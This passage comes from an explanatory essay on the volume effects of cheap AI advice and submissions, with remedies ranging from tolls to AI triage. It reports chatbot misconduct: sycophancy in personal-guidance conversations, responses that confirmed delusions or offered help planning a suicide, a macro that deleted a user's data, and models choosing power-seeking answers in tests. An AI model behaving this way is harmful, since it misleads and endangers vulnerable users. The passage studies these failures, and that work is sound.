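| Mostly weak claims | 625 | 5 percent | 3,000 | 4.8 |
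| Sound claims, twice as long to read | 900 | 60 percent | 6,000 | 6.7 |

If the additional appeals succeed as often as the earlier ones, the surge probably consists of people who should have appealed all along. But a sound appeal can succeed whether it is concise or padded, so the office also has to record how long each one takes. Few public bodies seem to publish both figures. British employment tribunals have suspended their statistics on awards and on the share of claimants with a lawyer while they change computer systems.

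A low success rate among people without lawyers also doesn't prove that their claims lacked merit, because they lose some good cases by not knowing the procedure. Having lawyers assess a random sample of dismissed complaints would give a better estimate of how many had merit. Success rates don't count settlements as wins, even though a claimant who accepts an employer's offer has gained something. But an employer might pay a small sum to get rid of a weak claim, so the size of a settlement would be better evidence of merit than the fact that there was one.

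Appeals against British benefit decisions rose by 55 percent in a year, from 30,000 in April to June 2025 to 46,000 in the same months of 2026, though the official statisticians don't say whether AI contributed. Claimants won 60 percent of the appeals decided at a hearing, the same share as a year before. But the cases closed that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, so most of them date from before the surge. Many of the additional appeals will not be decided until early 2027. If claimants still win about as often then, that would suggest the rise reflects unmet need.

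Suppose every appeal goes to a hearing and the overall success rate falls to 50 percent. If the original 30,000 appeals still succeed 60 percent of the time, about 31 percent of the additional 16,000 must succeed. The additional appeals would be weaker on average, but each quarter 5,000 more people would overturn a decision they might otherwise have accepted.

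## Advice given to a billion people

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice never send anyone a claim or a form, so a bad answer mainly harms the person who asked or someone close to them. Advice is also what people most often want from ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) cites OpenAI data showing that practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to questions, and health and fitness, made up 28.1 percent of adults' consumer requests in September 2026.

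### A small rate times a large number

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with an AI system, and one in a million contains a seriously harmful answer. That makes 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the developer then cuts the rate tenfold, to one in ten million, but use grows twentyfold, to 20 billion conversations a day, the number of harmful answers doubles to 2,000 a day.

All 2,000 are per-use harms, so better answers do reduce them. At the old rate there would have been 20,000.

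The effect of the doubling on each user depends on where the extra use comes from. Each person's risk falls to a tenth of what it was if the chatbot has twenty times as many users, each asking as many questions as earlier users did, but it doubles if the same people ask twenty times as many questions.

Benefits also grow with the number of conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 persuades someone to see a doctor in time, a billion conversations a day would help 100,000 people a day. Counting harmful answers is therefore not enough to judge whether a chatbot does more harm than good, but the count helps hospitals and crisis lines estimate how many people might need them.

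### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

Both companies have published rates for sensitive or potentially harmful conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show certain signs of distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken users' judgement. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the second study.

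| What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 15 per 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 7 per 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 15 per 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users |
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 7.6 per 10,000 Claude conversations |
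| Severe potential to distort a user's value judgements | 4.8 per 10,000 Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort a user's actions | 1.7 per 10,000 Claude conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 4.8 per 10,000 Claude conversations |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 1.8 per 10,000 Claude conversations |

The two sets of rates aren't comparable because one person can have many conversations in a week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cites 800 million weekly users. With that many users, OpenAI's first rate comes to 1.2 million people a week.

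OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot. To find most of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. Suppose 10 in 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 19 people in total, so an uncorrected count would be almost twice the true number.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the table would mean about 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential to distort beliefs.

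These conversations could mislead someone, but that doesn't prove they did. The last two rows of the table come closer to actual harm. They include users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then told Claude they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

The ratings also contain errors. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the counts for rare categories could still be far off. Conversations with moderate potential to distort beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model mistakenly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, they would make up about half of the severe count.

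Rates vary greatly by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. A change in what people ask can therefore raise the overall rate even if the chatbot gets no worse. Suppose the rate is 8 percent for conversations about relationships and 0.5 percent for all others. If the share of conversations about relationships doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the overall rate rises from about 0.9 to 1.25 percent.

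Rijo reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT requests fell from 51.6 percent in July 2024 to 32.2 percent in September 2026. Among Anthropic conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to discuss personal problems had changed.

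More recently, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that in about 6 percent of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much, in 9 percent of these conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The first two figures imply that Claude gave sycophantic guidance in roughly one of every 185 conversations.

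A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The test was deliberately hard, since the model had to continue conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, so the rate in ordinary use may have fallen by more or less than half.

### Distress that users bring and harm that chatbots cause

OpenAI's figure on suicidal planning mostly counts distress that people bring to ChatGPT. Some people would be in crisis even if chatbots didn't exist, and more of them will write to ChatGPT as its use grows. The figure on emotional attachment comes closer to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can become attached to a chatbot they don't use, though users may have been lonely before they started.

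Estimating harm from the answers requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Even with that reduction, the number of bad responses would return to its old level if use grew 2.9-fold.

ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. It seems to have misread a test in which the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI had selected those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The data don't support multiplying 9 percent by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week.

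Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that the company had published no earlier figures on how common suicidal thoughts and psychosis were among users, so the public couldn't judge whether things had improved. He proposed regular reports, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50 percent improvement in safe responses on difficult tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no new estimate of how many users are at risk or how often ChatGPT fails to respond to them safely.

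Outside tests can check whether a particular protection works. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that the parent was never alerted. This is strong evidence of a fault in the alerts, though tests on so few accounts can't show how often real families encounter it.

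In some cases ChatGPT itself appears to have made things worse. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes conversations in which the chatbot offered to help people talk to spirits or plan a suicide, and says that some users felt the effects for weeks or months. OpenAI didn't see how widespread the problem was because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The tiny team that reviews disturbing messages can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

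A chatbot can also take the place of someone who might have intervened. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have told one of them, and one case can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that confiding in a chatbot can lead to harm even when its answers are kind and accurate.

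### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one conversation in a million. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, a developer would need to test about three million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from much smaller tests.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Asked how to make a poison gas, it might refuse 9,999 times and give instructions once. An ordinary test records only a pass or a fail, and the model would almost always pass on this prompt. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a bad answer to each prompt, which shows how close the model came to failing.

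They then look at how this chance rises for the riskiest prompt as the number of prompts grows. Here is an invented example:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6 | Forecast |

The pattern is easier to see in powers of ten. The chances are 10^(−6), 10^(−3), 10^(−1.5) and 10^(−0.75), so each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. In general, the method assumes this relationship:

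chance for the riskiest of n prompts = 10^(−a / n^b)

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the example, a is 24 and b is about 0.3. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no bad answers, but could predict that at least one of 100,000 prompts would produce a bad answer about once in every six attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a one in 100 chance from one in a million. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also made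 useful forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

The largest set of prompts in these experiments was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of requests. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Induced use makes this assumption less likely to hold, because cheaper advice attracts new users with new problems. People trying to misuse a model also change their prompts when the first ones fail.

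Developers therefore also have to look for failures in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for signs that a user became more upset, then work out whether ChatGPT caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it misunderstood an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted the user's data.

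A search that starts from disappointed users will be weaker where users are happy with bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, so the search could miss many of these conversations.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. About 50 people will get bad advice, and the number will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If all 1,000 instead consult a single adviser with the same error rate, who gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them get bad advice and a 95 percent chance that none do.

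The average is 50 people in both cases, but the risk is very different. If the advice is about a medicine and the local hospital can treat 100 people at once, the hospital can cope with 50 independent mistakes, but a shared mistake would leave 900 people waiting for treatment.

One advantage of shared mistakes is that they are easier to notice and correct. A thousand identical errors would probably come to light even though fifty different errors by fifty advisers might not, and a developer can correct them all with one update. Shared mistakes are most dangerous when they do harm before anyone notices them.

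Chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. Different companies' models make different mistakes, and even the same model's answers vary. But a modest overlap in errors makes the number of people misled much less predictable. With 1,000 independent advisers, the standard deviation of that number is about 7. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 69, and it would not be surprising for more than 100 people to be misled.

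Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two advisers are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong 2.5 percent of the time, or ten times as often. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that different models produce similar outputs in creative work. If that is also true of advice, a second chatbot is a poor substitute for a person.

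Correct advice can cause trouble when everyone gets the same advice. Suppose 300 people ask a chatbot for a quiet place to walk on Sunday, and it sends them all to the same trail, which has 40 parking spaces. Each recommendation was good when the chatbot made it, and would have stayed good if fewer people had received it. This is a volume harm. It comes from the number of people who received the advice, so a more accurate description of the trail would not prevent it.

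### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on sameness, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative than stories written without it, but that the AI-assisted stories were more similar to each other. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in a study of brainstorming by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski. It also cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one by GPT-4.

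Variety is valuable when a group needs only one very good idea. Suppose 100 teams are looking for a cure, and each team's idea has a 5 percent chance of working. If the ideas are all different, the chance that at least one works is 99.4 percent. Now suppose AI doubles each idea's chance to 10 percent but leads the teams to only six different ideas. Every team is twice as likely to have an idea that works, but the chance that anyone finds a cure falls to 47 percent.

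Using AI to generate ideas can greatly reduce their variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of earlier brainstorming data in which only 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100 percent of people's ideas. This was an extreme case, according to the review, but ideas produced with AI were consistently less varied across the tasks.

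Research from 2026 treats the effect as well established in experiments but not inevitable. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Such comparisons probably overstate the effect on someone who uses AI for part of the work. The paper also cites a finding that training models to follow instructions makes their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied, so two essays can share few words and still make the same argument.

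*Dynamics of Collective Diversity* adds that previous experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and AI systems. Researchers have begun to test which ways of working with AI preserve variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), for example, varies the stage at which a person contributes to a story that AI otherwise writes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a review concluding that AI can reduce or increase the variety of a group's ideas, depending on how people use it.

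These results don't transfer directly to advice. If 1,000 people ask for the safe dose of a common painkiller, they should all get the same answer. Variety matters more for questions with many reasonable answers, such as which career to choose, where to live or how to end a relationship. Anthropic found that 26 percent of requests for personal guidance concerned work and careers. If a chatbot steers many of these people towards the same few occupations, they will compete for the same jobs, even if the advice would have suited each of them alone.

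### Sending people to professionals, or replacing them

Cheap advice could reduce demand for doctors, lawyers and therapists by answering questions that people used to pay them to answer. It could also increase demand by alerting people to problems that need a professional. In law, the rise in claims by people without lawyers suggests that cheap advice can create work for courts while reducing work for lawyers.

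Health is the largest category of personal guidance in Anthropic's data, at 27 percent, or about 1.6 percent of all conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 1.6 million about health. If 1 percent of these led to an extra medical appointment, doctors would have 16,000 more appointments a day. Some increase is plausible because Claude often recommends human help on serious questions, but Claude could also reassure people who would otherwise have gone to a doctor.

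Anthropic couldn't tell from the conversations whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. In 22 percent of cases people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. The rest may also have had such sources without mentioning them.

Counting appointments wouldn't settle whether patients are better off. Suppose 100 people notice a new symptom, and 40 of them would normally see a doctor. A chatbot correctly reassures 15 of the 40 and correctly persuades 15 of the other 60 to go. Doctors still see 40 patients, but more of them need treatment. If the chatbot is wrong about all 30, doctors also see 40 patients, and 15 people who need treatment stay at home. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the health of comparable people with and without access to a chatbot, including those who never see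 a doctor.

Some of the benefit goes to people who had nobody to ask. Anthropic reports that some users said they turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. They asked about matters such as immigration, medication doses, infant care and debt. Telling them to consult a professional is of little use, and the AI's advice is best compared with what they would have done alone.

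Suppose people without an adviser make a serious mistake 20 percent of the time, those who follow a chatbot do so 5 percent of the time, and those who follow a professional do so 2 percent of the time. The chatbot then prevents 150 mistakes for every 1,000 users who had no adviser before, and adds 30 for every 1,000 who use it instead of a professional. Total mistakes fall if more than one in six of its users had no adviser before.

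The break-even point is higher if chatbot mistakes tend to be more serious, for example because the chatbot encourages people to take drastic steps they would not have considered alone. It is lower if some people who leave their professional couldn't really afford one and can now spend the money on something they need more. If the chatbot's error rate falls to 2 percent, people who switch from a professional lose no accuracy, and people who had no adviser make 180 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people.

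## Fees, limits and automated reading as remedies

Making a chatbot more accurate improves its advice but doesn't shorten the queue of claims, papers and applications that people write with its help. Narayanan lists 50 kinds of interaction in which organisations relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they received. These include cold emails, cover letters, recommendation letters, insurance claims, copyright takedown notices and comments on proposed regulations. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and Narayanan marks many of the figures as unverified or as coming from companies with something to sell.

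The effort of sending a submission kept numbers down and favoured people who cared more or had a stronger case. Organisations can replace that effort by raising the cost of sending or lowering the gain from success, both of which are part of the sender's rule from the discussion of spam. They can also limit how often each person sends, or accept the larger number of submissions and get better at reading them.

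| Remedy | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fee, toll or deposit | The sender's cost | New York's congestion charge |
| Cap | The number each sender may submit | arXiv's limit of two papers a month |
| Identity check | Proof of who is sending | A national digital identity |
| Smaller reward | The gain from sending | The end of curl's bug bounty |
| More staff or AI readers | The receiver's capacity | Software that spots fake medical certificates |

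### Charging for a road instead of widening it

Delays on a crowded free road discourage some trips, but the time drivers lose benefits nobody. A toll also discourages trips, and the government can spend the revenue. This is the main reason economists prefer road pricing to road building as a way to reduce congestion.

In the earlier example of a widened road, 100 new drivers slowed everyone down until a trip cost $9 instead of $8. A $2 toll would raise the full cost to $10, the same as before the widening, so the new drivers would stay away. The 1,000 existing drivers would be no better off, since each would save $2 worth of time and pay $2 in tolls, but the government would collect $2,000 a day, less the cost of running the toll. Without the toll, the existing drivers gained $1,000 a day and the new ones $50, for a total of $1,050 before counting any pollution from the new trips. The toll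 would roughly double the total benefit, though drivers would share in it only if the government spent the money on something they value.

A toll can also work without a new road. The experts on Manville's panel, who disagreed about almost everything else, agreed that California's dispute over new lanes would go away if local agencies could legally convert existing lanes into lanes for carpools and drivers who pay a toll that rises and falls with demand.

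New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. A car with an electronic tag pays $9 at peak times and $2.25 overnight. The MTA, the region's transit authority, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11 percent. According to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), speeds between January and October were 4.6 percent higher than a year earlier, and the toll had raised $468 million after expenses.

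A comparison with the previous year can't show what would have happened without the toll. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to estimate speeds in that scenario and found that the toll made traffic in the zone 11 percent faster. Both figures can be roughly right if traffic would otherwise have slowed by about 6 percent.

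Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that many drivers use to reach it. Each driver there gained only a little, but there are so many of them that they received most of the total benefit. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), put drivers' gains at $14.3 million a week or more, excluding any benefit from the revenue. The researchers attribute the large gains to how much removing a few vehicles from a crowded road speeds up all the others.

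New lanes fill up within a few years, but the toll's effect on entries has lasted so far. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) shows that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7 percent. Entries by taxis and app-based cars, which can pay a smaller charge per trip, rose 2 percent and make up more than a third of the total.

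It is less clear whether traffic is still getting faster. Yellow taxis averaged 6.5 miles per hour in the city's latest figures, the lowest on record. SparkyData points out that the number of vehicles entering the area has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed during the 2010s. Speed also depends on how far vehicles drive inside the area and how much road space they have.

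The toll has had less effect on pollution. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that air quality stayed the same or improved slightly, and that the feared increase in pollution along highways outside the zone did not occur. But *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulances responded faster under the toll, a benefit that cost-benefit studies usually leave out.

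### Postage for email

New York can charge for driving because cameras record every vehicle that enters the toll zone. Email has no central point where every message can be recorded, so early proposals tried to attach the charge to the message.

Dwork and Naor wrote *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a stamp, so they suggested that senders spend computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time of sending. The recipient's computer would check the answer and discard the message if it was wrong.

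The puzzle must be fairly hard to solve and very easy to check. One candidate uses square roots in arithmetic with remainders. For example, finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23 takes some work, but checking the answer, 7, takes one multiplication, because 7 × 7 = 49 = 2 × 23 + 3. With a divisor about 300 digits long, finding the root takes roughly a thousand multiplications, and checking it still takes one. Solving many puzzles together must also take as much work as solving them separately, or bulk senders would do less work per message.

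If each puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who writes 20 emails a day uses a little over three minutes of computing time, and the puzzles can run in the background. A spammer with one computer would need almost four months to send a million emails. Dwork and Naor also let people exempt regular correspondents, and let approved bulk senders pay a fee instead of solving puzzles. The fee could go to the recipients.

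Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn about another $1 from it. Spammers had once charged a tenth of a cent per email, so 2,000 emails a day would bring in $2. To limit each computer to that number, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

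But spammers often use other people's computers, which cost them almost nothing. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would then have to take nearly six minutes.

The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, well below either limit, but many honest people send far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the limits would have stopped 0.6 to 1.6 percent of them from sending their usual daily email. The limits would have affected 5 to 13 percent when counted by the hour, which matters because people often switch on a computer and send everything at once.

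This is a strong objection to requiring a puzzle for every email. It is weaker against Dwork and Naor's original proposal, because exempting regular correspondents would spare much legitimate email. Laurie and Clayton expected schemes with such exemptions to be complex and fragile.

### Deposits that the reader can keep

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a refundable deposit instead. The reader sets a price, and a stranger must deposit that amount to get a message delivered. After reading it, the reader keeps the money or gives it back. The cost to the sender is on average:

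expected cost = deposit × chance that the reader keeps it

An old friend writing from a new address might have a 2 percent chance of losing a $1 deposit, for an expected cost of 2 cents, while a spammer would lose the dollar almost every time. Because the sender knows what the message contains before the reader does, the deposit shifts the work of sorting messages to the sender, who can do it more easily.

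Loder and colleagues compare a deposit that the reader can keep or return with a flat tax and a perfect spam filter. A $2 tax would block a message worth 50 cents to the sender and $20 to the reader. With a $2 deposit, the sender would still send it if they expected to get the money back. A perfect filter would block an advertisement that costs the reader $1 of attention, even if it is worth $5 to the advertiser. With a $2 deposit, the reader could keep the money and both would gain.

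The scheme depends on readers returning deposits for messages they were glad to get, and Loder and colleagues accept that some would pretend otherwise. It would also need a way to move small sums between strangers worldwide, which would attract fraud. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. But the recipients didn't treat a paid message as more likely to be worth reading.

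### What a $1 charge would do

The Storm pharmacy campaign sent almost 350 million emails to make $2,732 in sales. A fee of $1 per email would have cost it almost $350 million. An honest company that makes $30 per sale can now afford to send a letter personalised by AI to anyone with a one in 30,000 chance of buying. With a $1 fee per letter, it could afford to write only to people with at least about a one in 30 chance.

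A serious applicant would hardly notice a $1 charge. In the earlier Freelancer.com example, an application was worth $5 to a well-suited worker and 59 cents to an average one. AI had cut the cost of a tailored letter to 33 cents, so both applied. The charge raises the cost of applying to $1.33, so only the well-suited worker still applies. It screens applicants as ten minutes of writing used to, but the dollar isn't wasted as that time was.

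A fee does exclude some people, though. A dollar buys much more in some of the countries where Freelancer.com's workers live than in others. Someone who needs 100 applications to find a job pays $100, and those who face the most rejections are often short of money already. People without a bank card can't pay at all, and a refundable deposit doesn't help someone who has no money to deposit. The effort of applying was unfair too, because it excluded people who wrote badly or had no time.

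A site could avoid most of this by giving everyone ten free applications a month and charging only for the rest. People with few prospects would still have some chances, while someone who sent 1,000 would pay $990. This works only with an identity check, because otherwise people could open 100 accounts.

Small fees also do little when a successful claim is worth a lot. A 5 percent chance of winning $10,000 in court is worth $500, so a $1 charge would deter almost nobody, and a charge of several hundred dollars would exclude poor people with strong cases. Governments could instead reduce what people stand to gain. Schmitz and colleagues mention lower payments, narrower eligibility and fines for unsuccessful applications. Better AI can't get around such measures, but they usually require changing the law, and lower payments hurt people with undisputed claims.

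A fine works much like a deposit. If the fine for a failed claim is £50, filing a claim with an 80 percent chance of failing costs £40 on average, and filing one with a 5 percent chance costs £2.50. But many people with good claims don't know how strong their claims are. Someone who has never dealt with a tribunal may think a strong case has only a 50 percent chance of succeeding and decide not to file.

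A narrower remedy can target those who profit from volume. In the Netherlands, companies file objections to property tax valuations on behalf of homeowners. A reform stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain types of request, but homeowners could still object themselves.

### Caps and proof of identity

A limit on requests per person works best when a few people send a large share of the requests. An office might get 1,000 requests a month, half from 500 people who send one each and half from ten people who send 50 each. A limit of two per person would cut the total to 520 without affecting anyone who sends only one. If 1,000 people sent one request each, the same limit would have no effect.

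A cap on the number of requests also leaves their length unlimited. If the office cuts its total to 520 but AI lengthens the average request from 5 pages to 25, its staff must read 13,000 pages instead of 5,000. A form with fixed fields and short answers would help more, provided it leaves room for the facts of an unusual case.

A cap also requires the office to know who is sending. Loder and colleagues note that blocking known offenders fails when anyone can get a new address for almost nothing. The alternative, accepting messages only from approved senders, shuts out every newcomer. Japanese authorities restricted comments on a public consultation by blocking internet addresses, which was quick. But many people in an office or university can share one address, and a determined sender can switch to another.

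Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles many websites use to check that a visitor is human, no longer reliably tell people from machines. Digital identity is more robust because it ties each request to a particular person, which lets an office enforce a limit automatically. It can also fill in details the government already has, so honest applicants have less to do. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though quality varies greatly.

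An identity check doesn't show whether a claim has merit. It also doesn't stop a surge in which thousands of real people each make one claim, written with a chatbot or by a company on their behalf. Some people entitled to the service will lack the documents or the phone that the check requires.

### When AI does the reading

Offices that can't reduce the number of requests can use AI to read them faster. In triage, an AI system reads each request first, separates routine requests from urgent or suspicious ones, and passes some to staff. It can also check for missing documents, summarise long submissions and draft replies. Some governments already let AI decide routine cases.

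How much harm triage errors do depends on what happens to the flagged cases. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent, and an AI system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 925 claims, and 475 of them are honest. If staff spend 20 minutes on each flagged claim, they need about 310 hours, compared with more than 3,300 to read every claim. If the office instead rejects every flagged claim automatically, it saves those 310 hours but turns away 475 honest claimants.

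Asking several AI systems to judge each case helps less than asking the same number of independent judges. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. If nine independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 98 percent of the time. The majority of three such judges is right only 90 percent of the time, and nine models that provide two votes' worth of information would probably do no better.

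AI judges can also be consistent without agreeing with people. Hill describes a comparison by Addis and colleagues in which ChatGPT scored creative work repeatedly and was about as consistent as human experts. However, its scores had a different average and spread from theirs. An office that switched to AI scoring and kept its old pass mark could accept too many applicants or too few. These findings come from specific tasks, and models are improving quickly, so an office would need to test a system on its own past cases.

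Senders adapt to automated readers. Loder and colleagues report that spammers sometimes evaded new filters within two hours and could use the filters to find wording that got through. An applicant can similarly have AI rewrite an essay until another AI system rates it highly. The magazine Clarkesworld eventually reopened to submissions, saying it had an adequate way to separate human stories from AI ones, but Schneier on Security adds that nobody knows how long the method will work.

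Faster reading can also attract more requests. The office that can handle 10 cases a day and receives 9.5 takes an average of two days per case. If AI doubled its capacity to 20 and nothing else changed, the average would fall to about a tenth of a day. If arrivals doubled too, as the evidence from roads would suggest, the average would be one day, half the original time, and the office would serve twice as many people. The average would return to two days only if arrivals reached 19.5 a day.

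This calculation assumes that requests stay the same length. People used to have a reason to be brief, because an official might not finish a 60-page letter. If writers know that AI will summarise their letters, they lose that reason, and the official has to trust that the summary kept the important part.

### A possible rebound in evaluation

Organisations might also respond to cheap automated reading by checking more things. Hill takes this idea from Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built for fast, cheap decisions and named after Jevons. TypeSafe AI expects low prices to create many new uses. Hill treats this as a hypothesis that would hold only if latent demand for checking is large and other costs don't cancel the saving.

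Under those conditions, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them. It might judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or use one AI system to check another's work. The hypothesis would fail if managers learned little from the additional checks, if the law required people to make the decisions, or if nobody trusted the results. No study has tested it yet, and the figures on Jev's speed and cost come from the company that sells it.

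A rebound in machine checks could use up the staff time that automation was meant to save. Suppose staff check 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 monthly transactions and spend 10 minutes on each, or about 167 hours in total. AI then checks all 10,000 and refers the most difficult 5 percent to staff. These take 20 minutes each, so staff still spend about 167 hours. The firm catches more problems, which may well be worth it, but it saves no labour. If AI refers 10 percent instead, staff hours double.

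To test the hypothesis, researchers could compare similar organisations with and without cheap machine evaluation. They would have to record both the total number of checks and the hours people spend on them, because one could rise while the other fell.

### What governments have done so far

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges. Governments responded in 56 percent of them, mostly with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI.

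| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added friction | 14 | Blocking internet addresses in Japan | Deters people with good claims |
| Small redesigns | 13 | A service to verify case numbers in South Korea | Larger redesigns can take years |
| AI tools | 21 | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil | Laws often restrict automated decisions |

Schmitz and colleagues think the available responses would stop most surges from overwhelming a service, and are more worried about who would lose access. A government can introduce a fee or close an online form within weeks, and such measures have worked before. But they tend to deter people who are poor, vulnerable or uncomfortable with computers, who are often the people AI has just helped to apply. New computer systems and digital identity avoid this problem but take years and often require new laws. An agency that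 waits until a surge has begun may therefore be limited to measures that make applying harder, such as fees and closed forms.

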